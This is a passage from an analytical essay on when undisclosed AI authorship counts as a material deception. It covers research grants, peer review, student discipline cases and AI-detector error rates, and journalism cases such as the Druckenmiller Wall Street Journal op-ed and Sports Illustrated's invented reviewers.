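Her concealment probably meets the test, because the AI supplied what NIH had said must be hers. A researcher who hid only the AI's help with her prose would probably be safe. Nobody appears to have faced criminal charges or a False Claims Act suit over an AI-written application in the rule's first months, so no court had ruled on either kind of concealment. Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud. After *Kousisis*, good science would not excuse a material lie told to get the money.

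### If the science is correct

Some researchers think concern about undisclosed AI authorship is misplaced, because science exists to find things out and a true result is true whoever wrote it up. Castellacci and colleagues discuss a version of this view, in which computer help is cheating in chess because the game tests unaided reasoning, but research has no such purpose. They accept part of the argument, and part of it also holds under the materiality test. If a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, a reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds doesn't need to know who wrote the proof.

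Most papers don't come with that kind of check. A doctor reading about a drug trial can't re-examine the patients, so she relies on the authors to have understood their own analysis and looked at the sources they cite. Peer reviewers don't reliably notice when authors haven't done this. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a startup that makes AI detectors, found hundreds of hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers, cited by Castellacci's team, found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

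For these errors, the objection is partly right, because a journal can punish an invented reference without asking who invented it. ICLR (2026) did roughly this, using a system to search for references in bibliographic databases and on the web. At least three people then checked each flagged submission, because the system also flagged genuine works, such as foreign papers cited under translated titles. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. Courts reached much the same position on fake case citations.

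A hiring committee wants to predict what each candidate will do next. If two chemists have equally sound papers but an AI system designed one chemist's experiments, the papers' correctness doesn't help the committee choose between them. As Castellacci and colleagues point out, universities use papers both to judge results and to give people credit, and they can't give credit without separating the person's contribution from the machine's. AI authorship can therefore be material to a hiring committee even when it is immaterial to the paper's other readers.

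Undisclosed AI peer reviews can mislead an editor even if each review is sensible by itself. LLMs may be good at reviewing, so an editor might welcome an AI review. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a flaw that the researchers had planted, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could identify some flaws. But an editor asks three people to review a paper because she expects them to make different mistakes. A 2025 study by Song and colleagues, cited by Castellacci's team, tested leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics and found correlations above 0.8 between the errors of pairs of models. If all three reviewers secretly pass on a chatbot's opinion, the editor may think that three experts independently checked the paper when she has something closer to one opinion repeated three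 times. She would want to know this before deciding whether to ask for a fourth review.

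## Student work and the problem of proof

A history teacher who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War wants to find out what each student can do. Universities and employers use her grades to judge students without seeing the essays. If an AI system wrote an essay, the grade reflects the AI's ability instead of the student's, however good the essay is. A court brief or a medical paper can be useful to its readers whoever wrote it, but a school essay is useful mainly as practice for the student and evidence for the teacher. Undisclosed AI authorship is therefore most clearly material in coursework.

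Ungraded work can mislead a teacher too. If she collects thirty correct answers on quadratic equations, she will probably move on to the next topic, and the students who copied theirs from a chatbot won't be able to follow it.

Whether AI authorship matters depends on the task. Suppose a student writes an essay in Korean and has an AI system translate it. In a history course the argument is hers and the English sentences may matter little, but in an English composition course the teacher is grading those sentences. It also depends on what the teacher permits. If a statistics lecturer tells students to let AI write their code and grades only their explanations, a student who hands in AI-written code has made no false claim about it. If there is a ban, students know that the teacher cares. But a ban can also cover uses that don't matter to the teacher, such as having a chatbot fix the commas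 in a chemistry report.

### A basketball documentary in Hingham

In the autumn of 2023, all juniors at Hingham High School in Massachusetts had to research and present a historical topic. A student whom the court papers call RNH worked with a partner on a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. His teacher, Susan Petrie, said she had told the class that they could use AI to brainstorm topics but not for their notes, script or final project. The school handbook didn't mention AI, but it banned the "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" and presenting another author's language as one's own. RNH had also attended an English lesson that autumn on citing AI tools.

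Turnitin, a service that checks student work for copying and AI text, flagged parts of the script. Petrie then checked the document's revision history, which showed that large portions had been pasted in. RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The script's first and third footnotes cited books that don't exist, one of them by "Doe, Jane". When the head of social studies questioned him, RNH admitted pasting in text from Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate prose. The script cited other sources but not Grammarly.

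The school gave him zeros for the notes and script and a Saturday detention, but let him start again alone on a new topic. He finished the year with a C-plus. Petrie later worked out that, on quality alone, the notes would have earned 17 out of 20 and the script 24 out of 30. The gap between those marks and zero shows how much authorship mattered to the school, much as the FTC might use a price difference to show what buyers care about.

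RNH's parents asked a federal court to raise the grade to a B and clear his record. On November 20, 2024, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused to order this before trial (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The parents argued that an AI system isn't an "author", so copying from it can't be plagiarism. Levenson replied that the authorship of *Beowulf* and the works of Homer is also obscure, and students still can't pass them off as their own. The parents also argued that cheating requires intent, as a crime would. He found nothing in the handbook to support that, and thought there was ample evidence that RNH knew he was doing wrong. Their lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but this made no difference because RNH had admitted using AI.

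The ruling was preliminary, and the parents' lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*). The parents also faced a very high bar, since their main constitutional claim required conduct by school officials that "shocks the conscience", so a school with much weaker evidence might also have won.

### A score of 100% at Adelphi

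Orion Newby, an autistic freshman at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and according to Newsday, Oelze also wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student". Oelze reported that Newby had admitted in a meeting to using Grammarly, but Newby insisted that he had mentioned only a tutor's help with grammar. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both classed it as human-written.

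Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby that he had expected the office to make its own decision, and advised him to write back that AI had not written his essay. Newby appealed, and LaCombe himself rejected the appeal two days later.

On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. Adelphi had argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but Marber held that its general conduct code applied too. The conduct code promised students an adviser of their choice, a meaningful hearing and a finding based on a "preponderance" of the information, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not. Newby had no adviser, and LaCombe had ignored the two favourable detector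 results. Letting LaCombe hear an appeal against his own decision made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber also thought that Oelze's email undermined the accusation.

The email seems the weakest of these reasons, because Oelze never wrote that he had changed his mind and may only have been explaining how to appeal. The procedural reasons are stronger. Marber didn't decide whether Newby wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is reliable, but Adelphi did need to explain why three detectors had given opposite answers. Two leading detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). After the ruling, Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision. By then Newby's family had spent six figures on legal costs, partly because they feared that a second accusation could get him expelled.

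### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can wrongly flag a human text, which is a false positive, or miss an AI text. Recent studies of two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, have found very few false positives on human text without AI edits. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and every text written by recent AI models. But 200 texts is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of classifying all 200 correctly.

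In a larger test, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts (0.02%) but missed between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the abstracts that AI had rewritten. The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of an AI model had done the rewriting, so a school can't assume that last year's accuracy figure still holds.

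False positives become more common when a school asks a detector to find partial AI use. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very few false positives for the plain "AI" label. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate for single essays rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. An applicant's risk of a false positive was higher than the rate for a single essay, because applicants submit several.

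The hardest cases involve students who wrote their own work and used AI on it lightly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested published abstracts and found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited texts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags aren't exactly false, since an AI did change the text, but they mislead a teacher who reads them as proof that a machine wrote the essay. The paper warns that the risk is greater for English-language learners who use AI to translate. The Korean student's history essay could easily trigger a detector although she had done all the thinking herself. More than 96% of AI rewrites escaped both detectors after the researchers "humanized" them, or disguised them to look human-written. A student who openly uses AI on her grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a wholly AI-written essay.

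### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong accusations if most students are honest. Suppose a college checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector flags 90 of those. If it also flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, 9 of the 99 accused students are innocent. If it flags 5% of them, 45 of the 135 accused are innocent, or one in three.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Accusations that are wrong |
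|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 90 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |

The top row uses the rate that Pangram achieved on unedited abstracts, which produces almost no false accusations. The bottom row assumes that AI wrote only 10 of the essays and that the detector has a 1% false positive rate, and most of its flags are wrong. The risk to each student also grows with repeated checks. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who submits twenty honest essays has about an 18% chance of at least one. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a few students whose style resembles AI prose would be accused repeatedly.

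A college that decides cases on the preponderance of the evidence can't tell whether a flag is enough by itself, because it doesn't know how many of its students cheat. With 100 AI-written essays and a 1% false positive rate, 91% of flagged essays are AI-written, well over the required half, but the college doesn't know which row of the table applies to it. Newsday cites a 2025 report in which almost nine in ten college and graduate students acknowledged using AI in academic work, but that figure doesn't separate uses that teachers allow from those they forbid. The calculation also leaves out facts about the accused student, such as whether a tutor helped with the grammar.

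### Evidence other than detectors

In Hingham, the revision history carried more weight than any detector because it recorded how the script was written. The English department had told students to write in assigned online documents for this reason. Such a record can also clear an innocent student if it shows paragraphs growing and changing over several evenings. It isn't conclusive either way, because a cheat can retype an AI essay slowly, and an honest student who drafts in another program and pastes in the result will look guilty. Marber described no drafts or version history in the Adelphi case, where they might have settled what Newby had done.

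Teachers can also question students about their work. A student who can explain why she chose a source and what she cut from an earlier draft probably wrote the essay. But nerves or a disability can make an honest student answer badly. Newby's mother told Newsday that he has language and auditory processing disorders, so an oral test might have been as unfair to him as the software. Invented sources are useful evidence because a teacher can check them in a library catalogue.

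The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang over alleged AI use without relying on a detector. Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when he took the exam in August 2024. Its instructions banned AI tools "in any part of this exam", as Administrative Law Judge Megan McKenzie noted in *Order of Dismissal* (2025), which concerned a related dispute over his data. Yang denied using AI, but a hearing panel voted five to nothing against him. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel based its decision on his irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.

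A federal court dismissed Yang's due process suit in October 2025 without prejudice, so he could file it again, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. On February 2, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld his expulsion, holding that substantial evidence supported the finding that he had probably used AI. The graders' impressions are the weakest part of that evidence. People can wrongly flag work as AI-written too, and a panel usually doesn't know how often its graders are wrong. The sources and the testimony are better evidence because Yang could respond to each point at the hearing.

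### Discipline and fraud need different proof

Minnesota's panel also used the preponderance standard, so that standard can support penalties as different as a three-hour workshop and the end of a doctorate. Fraud is harder to prove. Many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence in a civil fraud suit, and a prosecutor has to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The plaintiff or prosecutor must also prove scienter, a culpable state of mind. Hingham's students, by contrast, had received a written warning that they could fail for plagiarising "unknowingly". A student who misread an AI policy can therefore lose a disciplinary case without having tried to deceive anyone.

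Courts reviewing discipline don't usually decide the facts anew, either. Levenson asked whether the school's conclusion was reasonable, Marber asked whether Adelphi's decision had a rational basis and whether the university followed its own rules, and the Minnesota judges asked whether enough evidence supported the panel's decision. None had to decide whether an AI wrote the work. Since courts leave so much to schools, schools should ask for more evidence as the penalty grows. A flag and a conversation may be enough to make a student rewrite an essay, but expulsion should require evidence like the revision history or the admission in Hingham.

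### Should schools drop rules they can't enforce?

Some students and teachers would say that schools should not have a rule nobody can enforce reliably. If software misses nearly all disguised AI text, a ban mainly restrains the people who obey it and puts their grades at a disadvantage. Wrongly accused students are harmed too. A family in Palo Alto, California, alleged in a lawsuit that schools were more likely to flag Asian and male students. No court tested the claim, because the family dropped the case on September 2, 2026, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated*.

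Colleges that keep giving credit to essays they know are AI-written also have the same weakness under *Escobar* as journals that publish papers with undeclared AI help. The objection is strongest against fine distinctions in work done at home, such as a rule that lets AI correct a sentence but not rephrase it. Teachers can rarely prove that a student broke such a rule, and in most subjects they would have little reason to care.

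The difficulty of proof is a much weaker argument against a ban on handing in an essay that AI wrote. Teachers have never had a reliable way to catch a parent who writes a child's homework, but few would conclude that parents should be allowed to do it. Kousisis's lie about the paint was material before anyone discovered it, and the same is true of a lie about who wrote an essay. A clear rule has some effect even when enforcement is imperfect. It informs students who didn't know what the teacher wanted, removes the excuse of confusion that RNH tried, and gives a school grounds to act when it has good evidence. Peer reviewers at ICML used AI less under a ban, even though many broke it.

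The difficulty of proof is a better reason to change the assessment. Newsday reports that some professors now have students write in class with pencil and paper, and that colleges can hold oral exams in which an AI tool responds to students' answers. In either setting the teacher knows who did the work and needs no detector. But an hour of handwriting can't show whether a student can spend three weeks in an archive and make sense of what she finds. To assess that, a teacher has to let students work unsupervised, but can reduce cheating by collecting notes and drafts along the way.

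## Journalism: an AI-written op-ed and reporters who did not exist

Newspaper readers mostly want to learn about the world, whereas a teacher reads an essay to learn about the student. Few readers care who typed a match report if the score is right, but they can also use a byline to learn whose opinion they are reading, what that person knows about the subject and whether anyone will answer for mistakes. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a column that a famous investor had written with AI, and didn't tell its readers about the AI use. In 2023 *Sports Illustrated* ran product reviews credited to people who didn't exist.

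### The Druckenmiller column

"Let the Bond Market Speak" appeared in the *Journal* on August 24 under the name of Stanley Druckenmiller, the billionaire founder of the hedge fund Duquesne Capital. He criticised the US Treasury for buying back its own long-term bonds to hold down their yields, the returns investors earn on them. The column drew extra attention because Druckenmiller had once worked with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and some people call him Bessent's mentor. Readers soon noticed lines that sounded like a chatbot ("that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice") and posted results from the AI detector Pangram, one of which classed the whole text as AI-generated.

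The next day a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it, and he answered "of course I used AI". According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he said he now writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He also didn't see why it was relevant: "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

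Columbia Journalism Review's *Laurels and Darts* objects that a calculator performs one task and can't build a financial model or choose its assumptions. The comparison does fail there, because someone who types a sum into a calculator has already decided which sum to do, while people often work out what they think as they write. But that doesn't show what Druckenmiller asked the AI to do. He may already have had a complete argument and wanted help only with the sentences.

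The *Journal*'s editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column, saying that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. He judges outside contributions by whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported that the paper did not mention AI when it published the column and added no note after Druckenmiller admitted using it.

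The *Journal* carried on as before after learning that Druckenmiller had used AI. Under *Escobar*, that is strong evidence that his use of AI was immaterial to the paper. His frank answer to the reporter also does little to show that he planned to deceive anyone.

Readers disagreed about whether the AI authorship mattered. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that people in finance paid more attention to his criticism of Bessent than to his style. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, joked that not bothering to write the column himself was "the sickest burn of 2026". Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosts a Bloomberg podcast, thought that in the long run the only sensible question would be whether the writing was good. The investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" for a public figure to publish an AI-generated piece without saying so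 in the first sentence. Frederick Kempe, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought the admission had taken away some of the dispute's power. Under *TSC* a fact can be material without changing anyone's mind, so readers who agreed with Druckenmiller but gave his column less weight after the admission count as evidence of materiality.

### One page, two rules

Gigot is much stricter with his own staff. In a follow-up column, he wrote that *Journal* opinion writers may not let AI draft a column or an editorial, because "our readers need to know we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *Much ado about artificial intelligence*). But outside contributors "aren't professional writers", he argued, and readers value them for their expertise and public standing.

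The distinction makes sense as a judgement about materiality. People who read Jenkins for his prose would lose something if a machine wrote it, while people who read Druckenmiller for his view of the bond market might not. But Gigot explained the two rules only after the controversy had begun. Until then, readers had little reason to suspect that bylines on the same page meant different things. His explanation also makes a staff byline a stronger claim of authorship, because a staff columnist who secretly lets AI draft a column would now make her editor's public assurance false.

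Gigot doubts that disclosure would work for outside contributors. In To Vima's summary of his column, he wonders whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. That would be tiresome, but editors would need much of the same information to apply his own test. They can't tell whether an argument is original without some idea of whether the contributor or the chatbot came up with it. Gigot could rely on years of acquaintance with Druckenmiller, but he would have to ask a contributor he didn't know.

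### What a signed opinion represents

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what people imply when they state an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors in the registration statement for a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug makers and others were lawful. The federal government later sued the company for taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it under section 11 of the Securities Act.

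The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A speaker who says "We believe our contracts are lawful" asserts as fact that they hold that belief, and Omnicare's investors didn't dispute that Omnicare did. But a reasonable investor may also take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the statement can be a half-truth. The Court limited this idea by noting that investors know people weigh conflicting facts before reaching an opinion, so a speaker needn't list every fact on the other side. What investors can infer also depends on context, including industry customs and how formal the document is.

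*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute that doesn't govern newspaper columns, but its distinction between holding an opinion and how the speaker formed it is useful here. Druckenmiller's byline implied that he held the opinion, which nobody seriously doubts, and also something about how he had reached it. A reasonable reader of an investor's column on bonds would suppose that he had thought about the Treasury's purchases and drawn on his experience, but most readers probably wouldn't suppose that he had chosen every word.

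Suppose instead that he had given the matter no thought before he asked a chatbot for something provocative to say about Bessent, found the draft persuasive and signed it. He would sincerely hold the opinion, so the byline would be true in the first sense. It would still mislead readers who took the column as the product of his experience, much as Omnicare's investors would have been misled if no lawyer had looked at the contracts. Gigot's phrase "genuine opinion" covers only sincerity. His more demanding phrase, "original argument", covers how the author reached the opinion.

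Druckenmiller's account fits the innocent version. He called the message his own and said he had thrown out many of the AI's suggestions. That implies he kept others, but the public doesn't know whether those were phrases or arguments. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that AI raises questions about "how much time and thought actually went into the piece". By the reasoning in *Omnicare*, that time and thought matter more than the share of words the AI wrote.

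### Ghostwriters

Gigot's best argument is that AI help is comparable to human help. Politicians and chief executives use speechwriters or hire firms to write their columns, and he suspects that Druckenmiller's staff helped with his earlier pieces for the *Journal*. Junior staff and public relations firms have long written op-eds for famous people without disclosure, according to Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026). If the byline on such a column means only "these are my views", the byline is no less true when software replaces the staff. Some judges worry that secretly ghostwritten briefs win undeserved leniency, but op-ed readers make no comparable allowance for Druckenmiller.

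The argument from ghostwriting depends on readers knowing the custom. The newsletter writer Richard Tofel thinks they "likely understand roughly how this works", so he finds the case for disclosure less compelling, even for AI. He would still require editors to find out who or what wrote a piece and to make sure that the signatory stands behind every word. The media critic Dan Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He thinks the byline on a ghostwritten op-ed is already deceptive, and he would require disclosure of both ghostwriters and chatbots. He writes that disclosure would weaken the author's argument, and that it should.

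If contributors keep quiet about ghostwriters because readers would be less impressed, then readers care who did the writing, as with the company's secrecy in *Basic*. Tofel's defence works only if readers already discount a chief executive's prose. He guesses that they do, which seems reasonable for presidents and heads of large companies. It is less plausible for a surgeon or a school principal, because few people imagine that they employ a writer.

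AI also differs from a human ghostwriter in ways that could matter to readers. A ghostwriter usually interviews the person who will sign the column to learn what they think, and can object that a claim is wrong. Hiring one also takes some money and effort, so a ghostwritten column is weak evidence that somebody cared enough to commission it. A chatbot can write a fluent column from a one-line instruction for someone who has no view on the subject.

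Druckenmiller's long public record makes up for this, because readers can compare the column with decades of his remarks about markets and government debt. A retired nurse who writes about staffing on hospital wards has no such record, so her readers have to judge her by the column itself. Gigot's requirement of "standing and credibility" therefore has some logic, but it favors people who could easily have paid a ghostwriter. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* pointed out that newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff write for executives and officials, so she thought it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI. She would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the argument or the draft.

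### What other newspapers ask for

Jung was answering a survey by Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Benton contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers and that none who replied was willing to follow the *Journal*. The *Los Angeles Times* lets contributors use AI for research but not for text. *USA Today* allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the *Chicago Tribune* wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans".

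The *Financial Times* had faced a milder version of the *Journal*'s problem earlier that month. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to shorten a draft of his column on US tariffs. After readers questioned the prose, the paper explained this in a note at the top and added that its code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process". By the paper's account, the AI only condensed Hausmann's own draft, so his column looks more like AI-assisted work than Druckenmiller's does, yet only Hausmann's readers got a note. The *Financial Times* had banned AI in writing and the *Journal*'s opinion page had not banned it for guests, so *Financial Times* readers had more reason to assume that a columnist had written without AI.

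A rule helps more if contributors have to confirm that they followed it. The *Washington Post* requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". A contributor who signs that after using a chatbot has made an explicit false statement, so nobody has to argue about what the byline implied. But the wording is so broad that accepting a spelling correction might breach it, and that breach would be as immaterial as the use of foreign staplers in *Escobar*.

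Pangram classed an August column in the *Post* by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as entirely AI-written. Schnell said that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. He also cited evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. If his account is accurate, the column was AI-assisted, but using ChatGPT to refine arguments is hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s confirmation.

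The *New York Times* tightened its rules for contributors in May 2026 and now forbids them to use generative AI "to create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their work. In November, after the paper published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics, readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram that classed more than 70% of the text as AI. In *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, Dupré (2026) found that Pangram also flagged several of Alpert's other recent articles but classed an essay he wrote for the *Times* in 2012 as fully human.

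Alpert denied using AI to write any of them, saying that he had at most accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions and that his style had changed over the years. The contrast with his older work is better evidence than a single score, because it makes it less likely that the software mistakes his natural style for AI writing. It doesn't rule out a change of habits or the influence of later editors, and detectors do make mistakes. Alpert asked whether writers would now have to document how they work in case someone accuses them, a question that also applies to students whose colleges rely on Turnitin.

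Editors can't enforce these rules reliably either. The *Denver Post* screens submissions with Grammarly's detector, but its editorial pages editor is still certain that the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Some publications label the work instead. Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* puts "Advance Local Express Desk" beside a reporter's name on articles that AI drafted, with a note at the bottom, according to a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The practice still drew a backlash, but critics could object because the paper had disclosed it. Abu-Fadel's own article credits an AI system as its author and her as its editor.

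### Reviewers who did not exist

On November 27, 2023, the technology site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated*'s website had carried product reviews by writers Futurism couldn't trace. One article listed seven volleyballs that readers could buy through Amazon. The profile of one writer, "Drew Ortiz", said that he "has spent much of his life outdoors", but Futurism found his portrait for sale on a website that sells AI-generated faces, PBS reported. *Sports Illustrated*'s website later replaced his byline with another name and another fake photograph.

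*Sports Illustrated* deleted the pages when Futurism asked about them. The Arena Group, which ran the magazine, blamed a supplier called AdVon Commerce. AdVon told Arena that people had written the articles and that it had used pen names to protect their privacy, a practice Arena condemned. The magazine's union was "horrified". Futurism also found invented authors with detailed biographies at TheStreet, Arena's financial news site, according to a passage quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

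Drew Ortiz's profile was false whether or not AdVon was telling the truth about how the text was written, though most accounts remember this as an AI scandal. Even if a freelancer wrote every word about volleyballs, nobody had the life outdoors that the profile described, and that experience would help a shopper decide which reviews to trust. A pen name alone would be a smaller matter, because a person with real knowledge can write under one, but the biography added a claim about expertise. Since the page invited readers to buy the goods, the FTC could presume that the claim was material, as it does with an advertiser's.

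Undisclosed AI use leaves more of a byline true than an invented author does. Druckenmiller exists and holds the opinion, and a reader who thinks he is wrong about bonds can find him and argue. If the *Journal* had printed the same text under the name of an invented "veteran bond trader", every sentence about the Treasury would be just as true or false, but the column would be nearly worthless as testimony, because its interest lay in who was rebuking Bessent. Anyone who sold bonds on the strength of the trader's experience would have relied on experience that did not exist.

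Invented people do the most damage when an article depends on their experience. In May 2023 the *Irish Times* published an opinion piece against Irish women's use of fake tan, supposedly by Adriana Acosta-Cortez, a 29-year-old health worker from Ecuador living in north Dublin. Four days later, as Index on Censorship recounts, the paper admitted that the article and the author's photograph might have come at least partly from generative AI. Irish readers might have taken the complaint seriously because it seemed to come from a Latin American immigrant. In *Omnicare*'s terms, the byline falsely implied that a real person held the opinion and had formed it from her own experience.

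Two years later, in August 2025, *Wired*, *Business Insider* and several other publications withdrew work by the freelancer Margaux Blanchard, who turned out not to exist. *Business Insider* had run first-person essays under her name, including one about having a first child at 45. *Wired* had run a feature about couples who married inside the video game *Minecraft*. *Wired* became suspicious when the writer couldn't provide the details it needed to pay her, and it admitted that the article hadn't gone through proper fact-checking.

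The essays described a life that nobody had lived, so fact-checking could not have made them true. An editor could in principle have checked the wedding story by phoning the couples, and it would have been sound if they had been real. *Wired*'s editors would still have wanted to know that their reporter was imaginary, because editors who can't check everything rely on the reporter to have made the calls. Whoever was behind Blanchard also stood to collect fees, which brings the case closer to *Kousisis* than anything Druckenmiller did. An editor who pays for a mother's account of her own life and gets a machine's invention hasn't received what she bargained for, however readable it is.

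Invented writers are also easier to prove than hidden AI use. Nobody needs an AI detector to establish that Drew Ortiz has no past and that his headshot is for sale. Whether a writer exists is a yes-or-no question, but Druckenmiller, his editor and Pangram can all give different accounts of how much of his column AI wrote.

### What Arena's share price shows

Arena was a listed company, so its share price offers a rough test of whether the *Sports Illustrated* story mattered to investors. On Tuesday, November 28, the day after Futurism's report, its shares fell almost 27% to close at $2.01, according to Houpt's *You can't write this stuff*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 0.1% that day, so the general market can't explain the fall.

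Company news is a better rival explanation, but the Futurism story was probably still the main cause of the fall in Arena's shares. On November 14 Arena had reported a quarterly loss of 48 cents a share, when analysts expected 38 cents, and revenue of $63.4 million against a forecast of $67.8 million, according to MarketBeat's *The Arena Group 11/14/2023 Earnings Report* (2023). It was also merging with Bridge Media Networks, under a new controlling shareholder, Manoj Bhargava. But the results were two weeks old when the shares plunged, and on the day of the fall Benzinga (2023), a financial news service, linked it to the Futurism story.

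| Date | News | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | The day after Futurism's report | $2.01 | down almost 27% |
| December 6, 2023 | Arena dismisses executives and Bhargava takes charge | $3.29 | up 11.9% |
| January 19, 2024 | Arena loses its licence to publish *Sports Illustrated* | $0.84 | down 33.6% |

The December price comes from TheWrap's *Sports Illustrated Owner The Arena Group Cans 2 Execs After AI Debacle* and the January one from Moomoo's *Arena Group's Stock Plummets Over 30% After Losing Rights to Sports Illustrated*.

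A fall like the one in November is good evidence under *TSC* and *Basic* that reasonable investors thought the news important, since some of them acted on it within a day. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the fall suggests, because the shares traded so rarely that a few anxious sellers could move the price. The shares were also about 20% above the implied Monday close six trading days later. The change of management may have caused that recovery, or investors may have overreacted at first, and one company's prices aren't enough to tell which.

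We also can't tell from the fall which part of the story worried investors. Arena had told the *Journal* in February 2023 that AI had helped to produce fitness articles for *Men's Journal* from the magazine's archives, so AI-written articles were already part of the total mix of information. The new information was that the people were fake and that Arena didn't know what its supplier was putting on its most famous site. Investors may also have feared that advertisers would leave, or that Authentic, which owned the *Sports Illustrated* name and licensed it to Arena, would take it back. *Basic* weighs both the probability of an event and its size, and even a slightly higher chance of losing the magazine would matter a great deal to a company that depended on it, as the January fall suggests.

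Materiality to shareholders also differs from materiality to readers, since someone choosing a volleyball doesn't care about Arena's licence and a shareholder may not care whether the volleyball review was any good. A drop in Arena's share price can't establish that it lied to investors. Macquarie's shares fell further, yet its silence alone couldn't support a claim under Rule 10b-5. An Arena shareholder would have had to find a statement by the company that was misleading because the reviewers were invented.

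### How often newspapers use AI without saying so

The largest count comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a study that used the AI-detection software Pangram to check 186,000 articles published online by about 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, within certain ownership groups, and on subjects such as weather and technology. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed any use of AI.

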